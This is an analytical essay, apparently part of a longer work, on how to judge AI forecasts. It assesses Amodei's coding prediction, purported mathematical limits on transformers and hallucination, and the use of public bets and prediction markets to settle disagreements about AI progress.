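Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his promise on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by 10 September at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first prediction has a number and a deadline, but the word "may" makes the second hard to refute.

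Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or which lines count. By the autumn of 2025 the answer depended heavily on both:

| What someone counts | Estimated share that AI wrote | Who gives the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40% | Claude, asked by The Information |
| Code everywhere that reaches production | 20–25% | Claude, asked by The Information |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | Redwood Research |
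| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |

None of these figures is an independent measurement. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the prediction, and the chatbot gave it an F, along with some estimates based on industry surveys. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It concluded that the prediction had failed even for Anthropic alone, although a minority of teams had reached 90%.

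Amodei disagreed, saying in the autumn that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". By the ordinary meaning of "90 percent of the code", he missed his deadline. The engineers' accounts in Nolan's report don't change that, because they described their own work in January 2026, not the share across a company.

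Even a correct figure would show less about productivity than it seems to. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines by hand and has AI write 900 more that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer has as much work as before. Redwood Research guesses that AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive.

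### Disbelief is not a forecast

A hospital that refuses to buy untested software may wait a year or two for something useful, but it won't repeat the mammogram mistake. Disbelief is a sound rule for products on sale today, because a seller who says a product already works can let somebody test it. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said that the hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*). He should demonstrate this, since his claim is about what AI can do now.

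The rule is a poor way to forecast. Nobody can demonstrate in 2026 a system that won't exist until 2030, so "I'll believe it when I see it" doesn't distinguish the systems that will work from those that won't. A measured trend can at least help to do so. In a mid-2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei pointed out that something that doubles every six months looks only one-sixteenth done two years before it is finished. Six months before the end, it is still only half done. Someone can therefore be right that a capability doesn't exist yet and wrong to conclude that it is a long way off.

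Trends are fallible evidence. If each doubling takes nine months instead of six, the last four take three years instead of two. If the target is four times as far away, that adds two more doublings, and often nobody knows where the target is. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put his confidence in his broader forecast at 70 or 80 percent and said progress might stop within months. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error of that size is small in a forecast about the next decade, but much too large for a promise of results in three to six months.

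A medical school can't wait for a demonstration, because the students it admits will be working many years later. In 2016 it needed to estimate how well AI would read scans in ten years, what the law would allow and how many scans doctors would order. Gans and his co-authors partly answered these questions in the book *Prediction Machines* by looking at what radiologists do. They listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overriding the machine when it is wrong. This list was more useful to a school than Hinton's confidence or a refusal to believe him.

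Someone who promises a capability for 2030 can't demonstrate it today, but can predict the steps toward it. Redwood Research asks Anthropic to make such predictions three to twelve months ahead, with clear criteria.

The two views about the burden of proof are therefore often answers to different questions. A person can consistently doubt that a product available today can replace a radiologist until an independent trial shows it, and also doubt that AI never will until someone gives a reason. If one person says that AI will do the job by 2035 and another says that it won't, neither claim should be accepted by default. Both are forecasts, so each person should give a probability and the reasons for it.

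## The view that some limits can be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof would be the best reason for saying that AI will "never" do something, because it would also apply to machines that nobody has built yet. For example, we know that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2, without having to try every fraction. Some doubters think they have such a proof about AI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) repeat their earlier book's claim that artificial general intelligence is "mathematically impossible".

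The mathematics in the arguments below is mostly sound. The problems usually arise in the step from the theorem to the claim about AI, which the theorem supports only to the extent that its definitions match what people were arguing about.

### Transformers that answer at once

A transformer passes a text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens (words or pieces of words) at the same time. This parallelism makes it practical to train very large models on many chips, but it also limits what they can compute. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a realistic kind of transformer can solve only problems in a class that complexity theorists call TC⁰.

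TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve at one fixed depth, however long the input is. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares to the running time of a program on an ideal, fully parallel computer. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, within limits, but not deeper. They can add up a long list of numbers, but most computer scientists doubt that they can follow every chain of steps that gets longer with the input.

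The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Assume that each number inside the model has only about as many bits as it takes to write down the length of the input. For a million tokens that is some small multiple of 20 bits.
2. A layer mostly computes weighted sums of such numbers, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do that.
3. The model has a fixed number of layers. Stacking their circuits gives a deeper circuit, but its depth is still the same for every input length.

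The assumption is fair, since real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on what transformers can do. To show that a transformer cannot do a task, one must also prove that the task exceeds that limit, and for many tasks nobody has. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations as a task beyond the limit, provided that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). Nearly everyone in the field believes this condition holds, but it is unproved. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves a similar gap for a task about students, in which mastery of a concept depends on a deep tree of prerequisites. It remains open whether TC⁰ circuits, and hence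 ordinary transformers, can do this task.

The list also includes planning in general, which covers problems whose shortest solution has astronomically many steps. No known program can solve all of those in a reasonable time. This does not prove that language models cannot solve far easier special cases, such as turning one stack of blocks into another, where one can always put every block on the table and then build the new stack. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their negative results hold only for "large enough" inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a hard problem.

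The model in the theorem has to answer immediately, which is the biggest difference between it and a chatbot. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model that can read its own earlier output falls outside their setup. A chatbot reads its earlier output every time it writes a token, because it adds each token to the text and runs all its layers again. A thousand tokens of working therefore take a thousand passes, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones.

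A shell game shows the difference. Somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps two cups at a time. The model gets the list of swaps as text and must name the cup where the ball ends up. This is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, and if it is smaller, which nobody has proved, no transformer that answers at once can track the ball through games of every length. The limit disappears if the model may write down where the ball is after each swap, because each step then requires only the last position and the next swap, and a few layers can handle that however long the game is.

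### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Saying that a language model hallucinates usually means that it states something plausible and false. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that nobody can eliminate this. They imagine a function *f* that gives the one correct answer to every possible question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from *f*. A "model" can be any computer program that always produces an answer.

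Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are bigger than others:

1. List all the models of a given kind, such as all those that run in polynomial time. Count each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Look at what model 1 answers to question 1, and declare some other answer correct. Do the same with model 2 and question 2, and so on down both lists.
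4. The result is an answer key that contradicts every model at least once. It is also computable, because a program can produce it by running the models.

A small change makes the result stronger. If, for every n, the correct answer to question n has to differ from the answers of the first n models, then each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

So for any such list of models, there is some answer key on which they all fail. The proof constructs this key from the models' own answers, choosing each correct answer to make a model wrong. It doesn't show that the key has anything to do with medicine, law or history.

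The argument also applies to any other program that answers every question, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate their answers. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) concedes that a related limit, Gödel's incompleteness, would also apply to human mathematical reasoning if that reasoning is a finite formal system. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal argument to models that choose their words partly at random, and illustrates it with a request that no human could fulfill either: "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating."

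*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" because there are infinitely many errors. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. An earlier paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion.

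Xu and colleagues name some concrete tasks, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles with each added letter and passes a trillion at *n* = 40, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially will fail when *n* is large enough. This is a real limit, but any person would give up much sooner, and a sensible model would say that the list is too long or write a short program that prints it. Xu and colleagues allow for refusals, so a model that never answers does not hallucinate in their framework.

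In practice, people worry more about things like a chatbot inventing a court case. Checking whether a case exists is not a hard computation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach. They also think it doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, for instance through a search engine. One could quibble with that, because a model and its search engine together are still a computer program, and an examiner could write a new answer key that the pair would fail to match. But that key would be no more relevant to the law than the old one, and the pair could still check every citation against a database.

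"Hallucination is Inevitable" also says that language models without external aids cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions, and calls this a "direct corollary". This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the proof, because the same reasoning would rule out the software in a pacemaker, which is also a computable function and also fails against some possible answer key.

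### Learning to be human-like from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, aim at a larger target. They claim a proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning possible in principle but not in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She only has to find, with some small but non-negligible probability, a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. They argue that if even this is intractable, the real task must be harder.

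The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies a stream of strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists think have none.
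2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Feed it the stream, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeating the whole procedure enough times to make bad luck unlikely. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise none does.
4. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nobody can do that, Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

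The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the mistake in the second step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he explains that Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof gives it arbitrary data. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure and still be useless on strings constructed to be hard, in which case there is no contradiction. Requiring the method to work on any data would repair the logic, but the theorem would then mean only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

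Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines can already do. It doesn't depend on the data being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. A neural network did so in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

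His objection also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. She has better data than any real engineer, but the proof requires her method to work on every possible kind of data, and no real engineer needs a method that general.

To fix the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a method whose built-in assumptions happen to suit it, as the design of convolutional networks suits images. Finding just any provably unlearnable part of human behaviour would not be enough. A person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key, but nobody would call an AI less than human for failing at that. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI unlearnable, not that it is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that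 nobody has proved it inevitable.

I think that is decisive against the theorem as a result about AI, though cognitive scientists may still have good reasons to distrust language models as models of the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues also go on to use the theorem in a way that makes their claim hard to refute. They hold that if an AI seems very human-like, its testers were not critical enough, which means that any test an AI passes must be a bad one. They could avoid this problem by naming an acceptable test in advance, as Carlini asks doubters to do.

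Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that the same is true of the open-ended environments in which people act. Even if this is right, a further argument is needed to show that a machine must have such a model to do what people do, since people manage in those environments without being able to predict them exactly.

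### Errors that pile up

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation. If a model makes an error at each token with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, then its probability of writing *n* tokens without error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, which is about a page and a half of English, that probability is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000. LeCun has called these models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", a phrase that *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) quotes as an informal version of the argument.

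The algebra is correct, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that language models regularly write several coherent pages, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The error rate is the easiest to doubt. *Beyond Exponential Decay* replaces the single rate with two, a higher one for a few key tokens and a lower one for the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tokens are real decisions with a 1% error rate, and the other 950, such as the second half of a word the model has already begun, go wrong only 0.01% of the time. The chance of a faultless text is then about 55%. The improvement comes entirely from lowering the average error rate from 1% to about 0.06%. Spreading the errors unevenly wouldn't have helped if the average had stayed at 1%.

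The simple formula's result depends heavily on errors being independent. If the model misreads the question in one run out of ten and then gets 10% of its tokens wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine, the average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the runs are faultless instead of 0.004%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit on success, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. That can't be right for faultless runs, because they have no first error to make others more likely.

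Errors that cause more errors do matter when a single error would not have ruined the answer. The arithmetic experiments give some evidence that they occur. The model Mistral-7B predicted the last digit of an answer better when the researchers gave it the correct earlier digits than when it had to write them itself. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for the effect, in which the error rate grows by a constant factor at each step. A rate that starts at 1% and grows by a hundredth of itself at each step reaches about 2.7% by step 100. But nobody has fitted the formula to a real model, so these numbers are only an illustration.

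*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) stresses that a model cannot take back a token once it has written it. The model can still write that the last line was wrong and redo it. Suppose it has the same 1% error rate per token as before but catches and repairs 90% of its errors. The chance that no errors remain after 1,000 tokens rises from 0.004% to about 37%, or to about 90% if it repairs 99% of them. Checking the finished answer also helps. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time and a reliable test can recognize a correct answer, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time.

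Finally, many answers don't have to be perfect. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer, which is how most people would judge an essay or a summary. The simple formula fits best where one undetectable mistake ruins the result, as in a long calculation that the model has no way to check. Even there, as with the Tower of Hanoi, a lower error rate would help, and the formula doesn't rule one out.

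### Infinite problems and finite tasks

The theorems are about all possible inputs or inputs of unlimited length, and LeCun's formula is about answers without a single error. Most disputes are about whether a system can do a finite task well enough, often with tools. For any fixed list of questions with correct answers, a program that stores the answers and looks them up will get all of them right. An ordinary laptop could store the answers for every possible row of Taelin's 12-token puzzle, so no theorem about what computers can compute could have shown that the puzzle was beyond AI.

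A proof can still show that a task would need too much time, memory or training data, but doubters then face a dilemma. If the proof covers every computer, it will normally cover people too, unless the human mind does something that no computer can, which the proof doesn't establish. If it covers only one design, such as a transformer that must answer at once, engineers can change the design. Letting the model write down its working, for example, was a very small change. A claim about only the original design would still be correct, but it would interest few people.

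### A prediction from a theorem

A doubter can test the limit by giving a transformer longer and longer shell games and allowing it to output only the name of the final cup. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, every transformer has a length beyond which it must get some games wrong. This limit does not apply to a model that writes down the ball's position after every swap. The tester therefore has to make sure that the transformer being tested answers at once, since many chatbots write out reasoning that the user never sees.

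The theorem doesn't give the length at which errors begin, and in principle that length could be very large. A model could first combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so 20 rounds are enough for a million swaps. If a large model fails after 50 swaps, the cause is probably that its training didn't produce a method like this one, rather than the limit described by the theorem.

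To make a bounded prediction, the doubter therefore has to guess the length, preferably after experimenting with small models. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028 nobody will publicly show a transformer with at most eight layers that gets 45 out of 50 random games of 100,000 swaps right without writing any intermediate steps. That prediction could fail if somebody finds a way to combine many more than two swaps in each layer.

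A success would not refute Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. They suggest training transformers on problems that people believe are outside TC⁰. If a model then handled harder cases perfectly, they would take that as a hint that the problem is in TC⁰ after all and that the conjecture is false. The doubter would lose the bet, but could either keep the theorem and give up the conjecture, or keep both and conclude that the guess about the length was wrong.

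## The view that people who disagree should bet

Someone who says they are 95% sure that AI will never do original mathematics loses only a little reputation if they turn out to be wrong and people remember the prediction. Some economists therefore think that people who disagree about a question of fact should bet money on it.

### The case for betting

Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that universities and journals reward academics for telling a good story more than for being right. He wanted them to bet on scientific disputes, and noted that the idea is old. Around 1651, chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged the established doctors to take 200 or 500 poor patients, divide them by lot, each treat half, and count the funerals. Each side would put up 300 florins. The two sides had very different theories of medicine, but to bet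 they only had to agree on which patients to treat and how to count the deaths.

A bet also expresses confidence as a number. In 1915 Alfred Wegener published his theory that continents drift, and other scientists called it impossible. Hanson imagines him offering to bet one unit of money against four that judges would eventually find in his favour, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents could then have taken the bet or admitted that "impossible" was an exaggeration. If they had ignored him, the offer would still have been on record in the 1960s, when geologists began to take the theory seriously.

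The economist Alex Tabarrok made a shorter case in the Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, whose forecasting model gave Barack Obama a good chance of re-election, had offered a critic a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver's blog, disapproved. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bluffer more than an honest person. Suppose a pundit claims to be 90% sure of something but thinks it only 60% likely. If he has to back his claim at the matching odds, he risks $90 to win $10, and by his own estimate he will lose $30 on average. Somebody who really is 90% sure expects to break even.

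The public editor worried that a bet would give Silver an interest in who won. Tabarrok answered that Silver should be willing to take either side at his own odds, so a coin toss could decide which side he got. I think this solves that problem but removes the penalty for bluffing. If the coin puts the bluffing pundit on the opposite side, he risks $10 to win $90 and expects to gain $30. This cancels his expected loss on the other side, so on average he loses nothing, whatever odds he announces. Letting the opponent choose the side would restore the penalty, but it would also give the forecaster an interest in the outcome again.

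### Some public wagers

Hanson mentions bets among scientists on resource depletion, computer chess, black holes and cold fusion. In AI the practice goes back at least to 1968, when the chess player David Levy bet against AI researchers about computer chess. Probably the most famous such bet was between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the prices of metals. A reader of the economics site Econlib (2009) recalled that Simon won and Ehrlich paid, but complained that other bets were "macho posturing" that distracts from serious debate. The investor Warren Buffett bet $1 million that an index of large American companies would do better than hedge funds, and his opponent conceded in May 2017, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

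The longest-running wager about AI is between Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2002 Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which, by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

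Turing had left open how long the conversations should last and how expert the judges should be, so the two men had to decide. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each spend two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
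- The judges rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition rules out a machine that judges accept as human but find less convincing than nearly everyone else. The rules also define who counts as human, excluding anyone with intelligence enhanced by a machine or genetic engineering. Each session must have at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass. Details like this are settled by a committee of three, with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two.

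This work proved useful in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have tried to claim the money, but he said he hadn't won, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet runs until the end of 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85% in September 2025, based on 524 forecasters.

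### The break-even probability

Suppose someone risks an amount S to win an amount W, and thinks they have a probability p of winning. On average they gain pW and lose (1 − p)S. The bet is worth taking if the first is larger than the second, which works out to

p > S / (S + W).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. At even odds it is 50%. A person who risks $3 to win $1 needs to be more than 3/4, or 75%, sure of winning, while the other person needs to be only 25% sure. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet $20,000 against $2,000, so whoever put up the larger sum had to be more than 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, sure. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, which requires the same confidence.

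An accepted bet only sets a limit on how likely each person thinks the event is. Two people who bet at even odds may think it 99% and 1% likely, or 51% and 49%. A bet can also be worth taking for someone who expects to lose it. Someone who risks $500 to win $1,500 gains on average if the chance of winning is above 25%, so they can be right to make such bets and still lose most of them.

### An offer to people who expect AGI soon

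In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that there was a better than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated, and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven events:

1. An AI system scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.
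2. A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on computing that would cost $1 billion to buy from cloud companies.
3. A system scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
4. A system solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt at each.
5. A system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
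6. A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026, or to make the same bet for the start of 2030 if the other person risked three dollars to win one. Two people accepted. One put $500 against their $500 on the 2026 bet, and the other put $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 bet.

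A commenter objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it was answering. The post had put the chance of danger at about 30%, while anyone who took the 2030 bet had to be more than 75% sure of two events on the list. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave AGI a 30% chance should consider them much more likely. They were probably right that the events were more likely, but the 30% estimate doesn't determine by how much, so a person could believe the post and sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett said that he would more likely than not lose the 2030 bet, and had taken it because the odds were good.

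He had also relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a difficult test, and on the best score at the time, 6.9%. After a new model did far better, he downloaded the problems and saw that many only required putting numbers into a formula. The low score had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point for his side of the 2030 bet. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, before either deadline. In February 2025, a play-money market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, still gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet.

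Barnett later thought he had reasoned poorly about almost every item except the robot. The bet made him and Besiroglu write precise definitions, but they didn't have to check beforehand whether the tests measured what they cared about.

### Small stakes and large egos

Most of these bets are small. A reader of Econlib (2016) asked whether all the open bets of the economist Bryan Caplan, who bets often, came to even $1,000, and called them a pittance next to his salary. Bets this small can fail to deter exaggeration. The bluffing pundit in the example above loses $30 on average, so he still comes out ahead if exaggerating brings him $50 worth of attention.

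Hanson answers that a record matters more than the money. He couldn't imagine that opinionated, risk-averse people were unable to spare "even $10 a year" to build one. Suppose a pundit makes fifty $10 bets at even odds, each on a claim with a 40% chance of being true. The expected loss is only $100, but if the bets are independent, the pundit has about a 10% chance of winning at least half, and anyone can look up the results. This works less well for AGI. Few people make fifty bets about it, and the bets they make aren't independent, because one surprising advance can decide several at once.

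The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, raised a different objection in an exchange with Caplan on Econlib. He feared that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas", and suggested that scholars' investments are their real bets. Caplan replied that investments cover only a narrow range of questions and bundle them tightly. That seems right for AI, since someone may own shares in a chip maker because they expect machines to prove theorems, or only because they expect companies to keep buying chips.

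Hanson would expect a bet only from people who say "this is the way it is", not from those who offer an interesting idea to think about. By that rule, someone who says AI will "never" do a task has to bet, but someone who merely doubts that it will doesn't have to.

Cowen also thinks that betting makes the winner celebrate instead of reflecting. After Caplan won a bet about unemployment, Cowen wrote in Econlib (2016) that the wage data should have led Caplan to question the premise he thought his win confirmed. Caplan says he doesn't want to gloat. In his "Bettor's Oath", published in Econlib (2013), he promises not to shame the loser, whom he considers more honourable than people who never bet. This doesn't quite answer Cowen, though, since a winner can be gracious and still learn nothing. Barnett did re-examine his reasoning, but he was losing his bet, so his example doesn't show that winners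 do the same.

### What it means when somebody accepts, or doesn't

Hanson advises refusing a stranger's bet on an odd subject, even one that looks impossible to lose, because the offer is a sign that the stranger knows something. Anyone who offers a bet publicly has the same problem, since whoever accepts it may know something too. This matters for bets about AI because employees of AI companies may know what an unreleased model can do.

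Suppose a doubter is 60% sure that no model will pass a certain test this year, and offers to bet at even odds. Half of the people who might respond know the answer and accept only if they will win. The other half know nothing and always accept. A randomly chosen person from this group therefore accepts half the time if the doubter is right and every time if the doubter is wrong. After an acceptance, the doubter's chance of being right is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%, so the doubter should expect to lose money. The same is true whenever more than a third of the possible takers know the answer.

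Hanson thinks the danger is smaller in a market on a well-known controversy, where many traders have already examined the claim. Betting against an insider is bad for the bettor but can help everyone else, because the insider's bet reveals something about what the insider knows.

A refusal to bet is hard to interpret. According to LessWrong, a person should generally either accept a proposed bet or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable, though exceptions include doubt about whether the other side will pay. A person who suspects a trap can follow this rule and still refuse, because the offer itself has changed their belief. Famous people also can't answer everyone. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado notes that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as he did, and imagines that the stream of challenges is exhausting.

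When asked why people who favour betting don't bet more, Caplan answered that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (quoted in Econlib, 2013). But few people accepted the Barnett–Besiroglu offer, even though Barnett later thought it was a bad bet for him to offer. One commenter wondered whether people with short timelines really believed what they said. Barnett's explanation was that they, like him, hadn't looked closely enough at the tests to see how weak the tests were.

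### Money tied up for years

The break-even formula assumes that the bettor had no other use for the stake. If the stake would otherwise have grown by a factor g, the required probability becomes g × S/(S + W). For the 2030 bet, S was $1,500 and W was $500. At 7% a year, money grows by a factor of about 1.72 in eight years, so the required probability would be 1.72 × 75%, or 129%. Even someone certain of winning would make more by investing the $1,500. A commenter objected to the offer on much the same grounds.

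The calculation applies only if the bettor has to set the money aside. Two people who trust each other can leave their stakes invested until the deadline, but then each takes the risk that the other won't pay.

**Donations to charity** get around part of this. Long Bets, the site that registered the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, takes equal stakes of at least $200 from each side, invests them, and gives both stakes and half the investment income to the winner's chosen charity. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* calculates that, after ten years at 7%, a winning $1,000 stake brings the charity about $2,967, while the same $1,000 in a fund for later donations would grow to $1,967. The bet is therefore better than the fund for someone at least 66% sure of winning.

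To break even on a bet with equal stakes, a person's confidence of winning must be g/(1 + g), where g is the factor by which the stake would have grown in an investment fund. This threshold rises with time. *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, by jefftk, puts the break-even point at six years for a person who is 60% sure and 32 years for one who is 90% sure. For the 27-year Kapor–Kurzweil bet, each man would have needed to be about 86% sure that he was right, if he would otherwise have put his stake in such a fund.

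Paying the winnings to the winner's chosen charity also weakens the penalty for being wrong. If a bettor thinks the opponent's charity does 80% as much good per dollar as their own, they would consider losing a $2,000 pot only $400 worse than winning it.

**Prediction markets** let people get out of a bet before it is settled. In Hanson's version, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank can't lose money, and people can trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Someone who bought it for less can sell at a profit before Monday, just as a 50-year-old can buy a bond that matures in 40 years without planning to live to 90. Hanson would also let people bet shares instead of cash, so that their stake keeps earning a return.

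A market still needs people who want to trade, and long-range questions give them less new information to trade on each year. Shorter-range questions are easier. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes a market for betting on which psychology findings would fail to replicate. Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics ran it, partly because of Hanson's paper.

**Chained contracts** were Besiroglu's own solution, and he and Barnett offered them with their bet, using two-year periods. *Tamay's Shortform* (2022) had explained the procedure with five-year periods. At the end of each period, both bettors tell an intermediary their current probability for the event, and the intermediary announces the two numbers together. The bettors can then settle according to how far the average has moved from the original odds. Suppose they bet $1,000 each at even odds and later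 report 80% and 60%. The average is 70%, so the person who bet that the event would happen could take 70% of the $2,000 pot, a gain of $400.

To keep the reports honest, each person must accept further bets at the probability they report. A believer who says 95% but thinks 70% may have to pay $95 for a coupon they value at only $70.

A commenter found a weakness in this scheme. Suppose that on the day of the bet the believer thinks the event 90% likely and the doubter thinks it 45% likely. Their average is already 67.5%, so the believer would gain $350 if they settled at once, although nobody has learned anything. Besiroglu answered that people who get better odds have higher expected gains in any bet. That is true, but the scheme was attractive because early payments would show who had been closer to the truth, and this payment shows only that the starting odds were not halfway between the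 two people's beliefs. Another commenter preferred to bet on events in the near future about which the two people's theories disagree.

### Money that is worth less to the winner

A person who bets that AI will soon kill everybody can't spend their winnings if they are right. Someone who bets that AI will make everyone rich can spend them, but the money will be worth less to them. Hanson noted in 1990 that hardly anyone would bet on technology soon making money unimportant, including people who expected it to.

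Let v be the value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. A person who bets on the event wins in the world where money is worth v, and loses in the world where it is worth 1. They should bet if

p × v × W > (1 − p) × S.

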